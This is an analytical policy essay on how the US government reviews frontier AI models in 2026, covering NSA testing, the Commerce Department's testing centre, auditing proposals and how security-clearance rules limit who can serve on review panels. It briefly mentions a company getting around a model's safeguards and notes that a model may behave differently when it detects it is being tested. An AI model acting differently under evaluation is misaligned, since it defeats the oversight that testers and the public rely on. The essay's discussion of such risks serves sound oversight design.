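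Under the White House order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" receives it. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The public release may come even later.

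The agencies therefore choose the reviewers. The reviewers see the model under terms that protect the company's secrets, but the order does not provide for them to see how the company trained it or decided it was safe. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still secret in September. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even admit that one took place. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a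 civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could prepare a model for them, and some tests may rely on software flaws that only the NSA knows about. These reasons do not apply to a list of participating companies or a statement of what the government will do when a model crosses the threshold.

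The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so a developer could release one even if it had alarmed the testers. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or describing any changes that had made the model safe.

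Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary programme was really a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. He also wrote that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball was writing in June, before the agencies had finished the framework, so officials may since have given companies clearer requirements in private. But ARI, an advocacy group, made a similar complaint in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for federal law, which describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

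The Fable case suggests that an objection from the government's testers may matter less than which officials hear about a problem. Companies also have little protection against a mistaken judgement, because the June order creates no rights enforceable in court. A company that disagreed with the NSA would have to rely on some other law or on its contacts in the White House.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

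The government also tests models at a Commerce Department centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In May 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre therefore has much better access than a researcher who tests the public product.

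In April officials hired a new director for the centre and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, experience that Ball thought the rest of the administration lacked. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. Hyperdimensional relayed reports that the staff had spent much of the spring under a stop-work order and could not communicate with other agencies.

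The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began to ask why.

The Associated Press puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, while Sexton gives $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than twice what JASON's whole programme cost in 2019, and JASON did not have to run AI models. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. One possible reason is that a slow or badly staffed evaluator can delay a release.

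In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

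Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Neither former official said this had already happened, but the arrangement makes it easier. The NSA's director must also consult Cairncross before deciding which models to designate, so Cairncross would have some influence over both groups of government testers. If the two groups agreed about a model, their agreement would be weaker evidence than if they were independent.

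More money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely they act in the real world. Testers have usually checked only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. A panel reviewing such a test would need the full record of the agent's actions as well as the score.

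The centre's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has about eight times the centre's budget. Altman has said working closely with the institutes in both countries will become more important as models grow more capable. British evaluators can offer an opinion the White House does not control, but an American company must be willing to give them its model, and their objections would not bind US officials.

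### The White House task force

In early October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. One of Clayton's deputies is Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. Michael's office let JASON's contract expire in 2019, when someone else held his post.

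The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If that period began with the announcement, it would end in early February 2027. The White House can extend the task force's work or pass its functions to an agency. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, the task force's members include the vice president and the defence secretary, and the outside participants include the investor David Sacks and the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice.

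The task force will examine how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain mainly responsible for managing the risks. One of the task force's jobs is to consider how much responsibility the government should have, so officials seem to have partly decided that question before the work began. Clayton has also stressed that "the risk of not being first is high".

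The White House told the Associated Press that Trump has separately asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. Sacks co-chairs the council and takes part in the task force, so agreement between the two groups should not count for much. His background is in technology investing, not the technical evaluation of AI models.

The two reports can only recommend action, and the White House will presumably decide how much of the task force's report to publish. If the council's report is public, FACA should require Trump to respond to it within a year. The NSA and CAISI don't have even this modest a duty when they test a model.

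### Auditors and evaluators at the companies

In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They promised to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended, according to the Hindustan Times. They also said they would try to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".

Both promises depend on what the designers intended. An auditor could confirm that a model does what its designers wanted without assessing whether the public should have it, so a model that writes excellent attack software on request might pass. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord. Since the accord is voluntary, the companies will presumably choose and pay the auditors, and no official will be obliged to act on an auditor's objection.

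Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have also promoted independent evaluation firms that would vet their companies' safety practices. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research have been developing such evaluations for years. But the Associated Press reported that the companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them.

JASON's members have other jobs, but an evaluation firm depends on paying clients or donors and on access to models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, estimates that there are only about five frontier developers, so a firm that offended one of them could lose access to a large part of its field.

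Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing would have if companies also hired their own evaluators. The government could test for dangers it knows about from secret sources, while private evaluators could examine how the company makes decisions. Nobody has assigned the work that way, so a company could use a favourable report on one subject to suggest that reviewers had checked everything.

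### Proposals for independent auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company as a whole, including models that only its staff use. They propose four levels of assurance. The first, which is about the best that current practice achieves, relies heavily on what the company tells its auditors. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and depend less on the company's word. The fourth would let them rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither it nor the third is technically or organisationally possible yet.

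They suggest that a company could show its most sensitive information to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The 1996 encryption committee used a similar arrangement, in which three members did not hear the secrets. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but should not unduly influence the conclusions.

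Payment is harder to arrange. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor. They think it is urgent to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies, but mostly leave this for further work.

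Ball favours private auditors with government licences. He argues in Hyperdimensional that they could pay far more than the civil service, buy computing power quickly and invent new methods, such as continuous audits done partly by AI. Foreign governments might also trust a private body more than an American agency. Besides his new job at OpenAI, Ball has an interest in the idea through his affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that promotes such auditors. He concedes that at first they would mostly check whether companies followed their own safety plans, but replies that those plans are currently the best available and that auditors would learn from experience how to improve them.

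In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would license "independent verification organizations" to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) praised the bill for creating a market for oversight outside the companies. According to Sexton, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

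That would give private reviewers a duty they now lack, to warn an official who has the power to act. But Sexton points out that the companies would pay the verifiers, and that neither verifiers nor officials would have to decide before a release whether to block it. The Secretary could also ignore a warning for political reasons. Competition in a market for verifiers may make them cheaper and faster, but it may also make them more lenient.

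ARI would start with government examiners because it thinks no healthy market for private verifiers exists yet. Private verifiers would come in later, one risk area at a time, after an official had certified that enough of them were competent. ARI's plan covers developers that have trained or started training a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

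| Phase | Who examines a developer in each risk area |
|---|---|
| One | The government |
| Two | The government and one accredited verifier that the developer selects |
| Three | Two accredited verifiers, one selected by the developer and one by the government |

The government would conduct some examinations itself in every phase, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work. Private verifiers could decide whether a developer had followed its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework was good enough, because that judgement would influence future rules. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a dangerous model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

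Assigning one of the two verifiers is a sensible protection because it stops a company from choosing both. Under the court deadline, the government would also have had to justify an order like the one against Fable 5. But ARI's plan depends on the government's ability to hire good examiners, which the centre's recent history gives some reason to doubt.

### Proposals for vetting before release

Sexton proposes mandatory vetting that would use classified input and could keep a model off the market. He is open to either the Commerce Department's centre or private verifiers doing it. The centre could use secret information more easily, but giving it control over releases would make it easier for a president to punish or favour a company. In either case, Sexton recommends that Congress give the centre at least $100 million a year.

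Compulsory testing could achieve very little without the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a framework that would have the centre evaluate every frontier model without being able to block any. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline, so the rule would restrain them less if the centre had fewer staff. The institute suggested that a government evaluator might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are so few frontier developers.

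An earlier Federation of American Scientists memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposed an enlarged centre with classified duties, 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. The centre would test the most sensitive models on computers cut off from outside networks, because a foreign government might try to steal the models or the nuclear weapons data used to test them. Without such a facility, it could not safely hold the models' weights, and some evaluations would be impossible.

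The enlarged centre's director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could send warnings directly to the National Security Council. After three years, Congress's auditors would assess the centre and a National Academies committee would judge its technical rigour. The committee would be a useful outside check, but three years is a long wait when companies release new models every few months.

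### Proposals closest to a cleared panel

A more recent plan comes closer to giving the classified tests an outside check. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, leaving no qualified outsider able to catch the agency's mistakes. She wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, and suggests the Institute for Defense Analyses and a centre run by MITRE, among others. JASON has worked under both the Institute and MITRE.

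These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work, so they do depend on the government. Liu treats their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, which they are for speed and access, but they are a drawback for independence. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and the assessors would probably have to finish within the same 30 days as the government's testers. Liu acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money.

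In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) proposes a standing institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. He compares it to the early RAND Corporation, whose researchers helped develop the basic ideas of nuclear strategy. An endowment that donors could not take back and a location away from political capitals would protect the institute from losing its funding the way JASON did.

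The scholars at Wallsten's proposed institute would study companies' incentives and whether safety rules constrain the companies, which he says would not require access to private models or training data. They could publish freely and would need no clearances. But they could not check whether the NSA had tested a model properly, so the institute would complement a cleared panel rather than replace it. Wallsten thinks government bodies are too fragile for long-term work, and cites the Safety Institute, which the government dismantled and repurposed in less than two years.

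A speaker on a Lawfare podcast complained that existing proposals for AI institutions lack the design features that would make them credible and independent. This is a fair criticism of plans with little detail about who would pick the reviewers or publish their objections, but it is too harsh on Wallsten, who gives a lot of thought to independence.

None of these proposals would create a standing panel on JASON's model, with part-time academic members who choose one another and can study secret material for several agencies. The government may already have the authority to use JASON itself. After the group lost its contract in 2019, Congress directed the Pentagon to consult it regularly, including on "methods to defeat existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security", according to the Federation of American Scientists. That wording is broad enough to cover a review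 of the NSA's classified tests, but the review would require a Pentagon contract in force and an agency willing to order it. Funding is not guaranteed either, since the Pentagon requested nothing for JASON in fiscal 2021 and the House had to add $3 million to cover its overheads.

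## Whom a clearance requirement keeps out of AI review

An outside check on the NSA's classified AI tests would need experts who can read secret material. But requiring every reviewer to hold a clearance would exclude many people who understand frontier AI, mainly because they are foreign citizens or do not want the duties that come with one. The loss would probably be greatest in subjects such as alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Reviewers in these subjects seldom need government secrets.

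### Citizenship

*Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) normally limits clearances to American citizens, including naturalised ones. It lets an agency give a foreign citizen limited access to a specific project if the person has special expertise and the agency has compelling reasons. Investigators must be able to check the person's previous ten years, and the material must be no more sensitive than what the United States could release to the person's own country.

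Contractors face stricter rules, set out in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. A foreign citizen can get a permit only if they have unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. The permit does not cover Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data, intelligence or communications security. It ends with the project, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the agency that conducts most federal background investigations.

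This exception would do little for an AI panel. It does not cover nuclear data or threat intelligence, two of the three kinds of AI evidence most likely to be classified. It might cover a cyber test classified as Secret, but the NSA is an intelligence agency and could well treat its tests as intelligence. An agency has more freedom if it hires the expert directly as a consultant, because the contractor rules then do not apply and the 1995 order lets an agency head make exceptions.

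It is hard to say how many leading AI researchers in the United States are not citizens, because most studies record where people come from or where they studied. Axios' *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign* (2019) reported that more than half of the very best came from other countries. That estimate was based on only 113 researchers, who wrote 30 papers chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) drew on a larger sample that used undergraduate degrees as a rough proxy for country of origin. By that method, someone who earned an undergraduate degree in Beijing and later became a US citizen still counts as Chinese.

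International students earned nearly 60 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in the last decade, according to the National Security Policy Center (2026). Few of them would have been citizens when they graduated, but some have since left the country and others have naturalised. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, a survey by a Georgetown University research centre, suggests that non-citizens with AI doctorates who work in the United States are more likely to plan on permanent residence or citizenship than those who work elsewhere. But of those in the United States who reported immigration difficulties, 77 per cent said these made them more likely to leave.

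The rule also excludes most experts who work abroad. Brundage and 47 colleagues wrote the auditing proposal, and at least nine of the 48 listed a British or Canadian university or research institute as their affiliation. A British clearance would not entitle any of them to read American secrets, because the United States decides what to release country by country. The UK AI Security Institute would probably find it easier to receive a test result from the US government and show it to its British-cleared staff than to lend an expert to an American panel.

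### Foreign family, funding and travel

A naturalised researcher can meet the citizenship rule and still have trouble with the background investigation. The 1995 order requires "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion" and directs officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. It forbids discrimination by national origin, but an investigator could still reasonably ask whether a foreign government might pressure a researcher's parents. The Carnegie Endowment's sample of 675 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference included 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions, many of whom presumably have family in China. The government does not say in its 2026 progress reports on vetting how often such ties lead to a refusal.

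People with clearances must also let investigators obtain their financial, credit and foreign travel records if, for example, there are grounds to suspect a leak or they have unexplained wealth. This consent lasts for three years after their access ends. For especially sensitive material, such as the workings of ciphers or nuclear weapons, they must file a financial disclosure that covers their spouse and dependent children, and report relevant foreign travel. An academic who attends several conferences abroad each year would have many trips to report.

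Foreign money can also keep out a whole organisation. Under the contractor rules, a company or non-profit needs its own clearance before its staff can see classified material. It must be organised under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and satisfy the government that no foreign interest has too much influence over it. Officials can ask it to reduce its foreign income or separate the part that does classified work. It cannot apply on its own, so a small evaluation group with foreign donors would first have to find an agency or cleared contractor to sponsor it.

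The group's experts could instead consult for a cleared organisation such as MITRE. They would generally have to read classified material on that organisation's premises, and each would still need a clearance.

### Waiting for a clearance

The latest official figures use two different measures. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) covers the whole executive branch but leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, reports DCSA's newer figures for all defence contractor cases.

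| Measure, in days from start to finish | Top Secret and other high-risk cases | Secret and other moderate-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Executive branch, fastest 90 per cent, January to March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| Government target | 75 | 40 |
| Defence contractors, average of all initial clearances | 243 | 197 |

The council expected its figures to change very little in the following quarter. For contractors, the investigation for a Top Secret clearance takes 97 days on average and the decision that follows takes 126 days, so hiring more investigators would reduce only part of the delay.

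Older figures for clearance waiting times are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 per cent of the data it analysed on these times were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more. Much of the data officials gave Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the waits. The agency responsible for most of the errors says it has corrected its method for data from fiscal 2025 onward.

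If clearance took the average time for contractors, an expert who began the process on the first day of a 30-day government test would get a Top Secret clearance about seven months after the test ended. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so a late reviewer would often be commenting on a product that had since changed.

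Agencies can grant temporary eligibility, even for Top Secret information, when early checks turn up nothing adverse. It normally lasts up to a year. Foreign citizens cannot get it, and access to nuclear weapons data requires at least a final Secret clearance. Whoever controls a compartment decides whether to admit someone with temporary eligibility, and admission can be slow even for people with final clearances. In March 2026 contractors complained to NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises the government on industrial security, that problems with nominations for compartmented intelligence had gone unresolved for over a year.

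### Refusing the secrecy

Some experts who could get a clearance do not want one. The Performance Accountability Council concedes that many qualified people have given up on working for the government because of the vetting process. The lasting duty of secrecy may put off even more academics.

A clearance can delay publication, which is a heavy burden in a field where people build careers by publishing quickly. Suppose a researcher learns in a secret briefing that an NSA test exposed a weakness in a model, and a year later she finds the same weakness in her own laboratory. She might have to show that her paper did not draw on the briefing, and she would be wise to ask the agency before publishing. A colleague who had never held a clearance could publish without asking. Phil Karn had a similar problem in mind in 1993, when he predicted that leading cryptographers would refuse to submit their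 work to government censorship.

Two encryption reviews in the 1990s give a rough idea of how many might refuse. Six of the 11 people NIST invited to examine SKIPJACK did not accept, and three of the 16 members of the 1996 committee declined clearances. Some of NIST's six may have been busy, or unwilling to help with Clipper at all. The 1996 figure may be too low, because the committee's members joined knowing the subject involved secrets.

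### Conflicts of interest

Many people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, and some still own shares. A clearance does not address this conflict of interest. Investigators check a person's finances for signs of debt, bribery or unexplained wealth, and a large shareholding in an AI company is easy to explain. A former employee with millions of dollars at stake could therefore get a clearance more easily than an independent researcher with a foreign passport.

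Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period between working in industry and auditing, but someone who left a laboratory two years ago will not have worked on its current models. Letting people review only companies in which they have no stake would still leave conflicts of interest. There are about five frontier developers, so a shareholder in one could profit from a harsh report on a rival.

Nobody seems to have counted how many qualified AI reviewers have such interests. Nine of the 14 members of the Academies' drug-pricing committee that POGO examined had ties to industry or other interests. Frontier AI is a smaller industry that has hired heavily from universities, so a similar share would not be surprising.

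### A worked example

The pessimistic case assumes that 60 of every 100 qualified reviewers working in the United States are not citizens. This would be right if the group resembled recent graduates of AI doctoral programmes and none of the foreign students had naturalised. The optimistic case assumes that half of these 60 have become citizens, which is a guess, and the true number could be higher. The refusal rates come from the 1996 committee and the SKIPJACK review.

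| | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified reviewers | 100 | 100 |
| Not citizens | 30 | 60 |
| Citizens | 70 | 40 |
| Share of citizens who refuse a clearance | 3 in 16 | 6 in 11 |
| Reviewers left | 57 | 18 |

A clearance requirement would therefore exclude between 43 and 82 of the 100. The range is wide because nobody has good figures for either citizenship or refusal, but losing even 43 would be serious in a field with few specialists.

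Foreign ties could reduce the optimistic figure considerably. The 30 naturalised citizens are the most likely to have close relatives abroad. If all of them failed the background investigation, which is very unlikely, about 33 reviewers would be left instead of 57. The pessimistic figure would change less, because it already excludes everyone who came as a foreign student. Adding separate rates for citizenship and foreign ties would count many of the same people twice.

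Conflicts of interest would shrink the pool of reviewers for any panel. If half of them had a disqualifying interest, an uncleared panel could choose from 50 people and a cleared one from about 28 in the optimistic case or 9 in the pessimistic one. This assumes conflicts are equally common among people who would accept a clearance and people who would not. They may be more common among those who accept, since former company staff are used to secrecy agreements.

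The wait for a clearance excludes nobody permanently, but it could matter most when a decision is urgent. If none of the 57 already held a clearance, hardly any could take part in a 30-day review.

### Which subjects lose the most

These averages cover subjects that differ widely. The Department of Energy, which includes NNSA, has nearly 121,000 cleared employees under continuous vetting, according to ExecutiveGov. Contractors account for roughly 984,000 more enrolments in DCSA's programme. These totals include guards, clerks and engineers of every kind, so they do not show how many people could judge a model's answer about weapon design. But anyone who has worked with real warhead data or built secret cyber tools must already have a clearance, so a clearance requirement would exclude few of the people a panel needs most for these subjects.

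Much less is known about specialists in alignment, model evaluation and interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Official vetting statistics do not sort people by research field. The Federation of American Scientists' memo on an enlarged testing centre proposes assigning 40 to 60 per cent of the staff to technical research in these areas, but it does not estimate how many suitable people could get clearances. Most of this work takes place in companies, universities and non-profit groups that have had little reason to get their staff cleared, so the share of these specialists with clearances is probably low.

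These specialists usually don't need classified information, and JASON did its 2016 study of AI without it. They mainly need a model's weights, its training records and permission to run their own tests.

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An evaluation expert might notice this from the details of the test when a cyber specialist would not. If the NSA's test is secret, the expert needs a clearance to see those details. A panel on classified cyber tests therefore needs at least a few cleared members from outside the cyber field.

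### Clearing only some of the members

The government could require clearances only for the members who will read secret material, as the 1996 committee did. If a panel of 12 needed four people for classified sessions, it could fill the other eight places from the full 100. The cleared members could start as soon as they had access, while the others worked on the company's own evidence.

The drawback is that the eight uncleared members would have to take the secret evidence on trust. This worked well in 1996 because the cleared members found that the secrets made little difference. On an AI panel, the judgment of whether a model was safe to release might depend on a secret test. The uncleared members would then have to accept their colleagues' word or say plainly that they could not endorse that part of the report. Readers should be able to see which members read what. Otherwise, eight signatures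 from people who never saw the test would make the conclusion look better supported than it was.

### Sanitising the question

Officials can sometimes ask a useful question without revealing the secret behind it. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from a source inside a foreign service that spies plan to steal a model's weights through a particular supplier. The agency could ask uncleared engineers what someone with that supplier's access could copy, and how the AI company would notice. The engineers would not need to know about the source or the country.

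But the agency would write the question and could leave out the awkward part, deliberately or not. An official might omit a detail that seemed unimportant but was technically decisive, and the engineers could then solve the wrong problem. A cleared specialist from outside the agency could compare the public question with the classified one and warn the panel if the public version was misleading. Someone would also have to approve the wording, and the Academies' dispute over nuclear fuel shows that officials can take months to agree on what is safe to release. The answer could become classified, as the power grid report did.

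### Clearing a reserve in advance

A reserve of cleared experts would remove most of the delay. Officials take about two days to accept an existing clearance when its holder moves between organisations within the Department of War, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That is well within a 30-day test, though access to a compartment could take longer.

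The rules make such a reserve difficult to create. The 1995 order prohibits clearances beyond actual requirements, and the contractor rules forbid companies to build up "a cache of cleared employees". However, the order allows an agency to clear someone who has a "demonstrated, foreseeable need" for access. Members of a standing panel that reviewed several models a year could probably meet this condition, much as JASON's members do, but people listed only because they might be useful one day probably could not.

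Under the order, agencies are also supposed to reapprove, without a new investigation, people who left the government within the previous two years, provided that their last investigation is less than five years old and nothing suggests a problem. This would speed up clearances, but a reserve made up mostly of recent officials would look like the government reviewing itself.

Even a well-chosen reserve would still exclude foreign citizens and people who refuse clearances. It would also cost money when it had little work, since members need secure places to work. Providing those places may be getting easier. A speaker at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting described an arrangement that lets universities and small contractors do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems without building their own facilities.

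### Using company agreements where there is no state secret

For most evidence about a frontier model, a nondisclosure agreement with the company is enough, and the company can sign one within days. Requiring this instead of a clearance would let in many of the people whom the worked example excludes, particularly in alignment and interpretability.

The company would still decide who gets in and what they may publish, unless it had to accept standard contract terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to show directly. That could widen access, but the auditors would have to check that the tool had left nothing out, and they could hardly rely on a tool supplied by the company under review.

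A panel that relied on company agreements alone could judge how a company trained and tested its model, but would have to accept the government's word about the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

### The risk of leaks

Security officials can fairly reply that every additional reader might leak a secret, lose a document or attract a foreign spy. If each of n readers has an independent chance p of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an invented value of one in 1,000 for p, the risk is about 1 per cent for ten readers and about 9.5 per cent for 100. The risk depends on how many people can read the particular secret, so the fact that a million people already have clearances does not answer the objection.

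The objection is strongest against giving more foreign citizens access to classified material, and against letting a whole reserve read files that only a few members need. It is much weaker against the other remedies. Clearing four panel members instead of 12 means fewer people know the secret, and a properly sanitised question does not reveal it, though a carelessly sanitised one might let a clever reader guess the source.

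Reviews under company agreements put no state secrets at risk, but they can expose valuable commercial secrets. A spy who obtained a model's weights might do more damage than one who read a Secret report. A company can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on its own machines and not letting them take copies. A clearance alone would not stop an American from copying the files, and a foreign citizen could do useful work under these restrictions.
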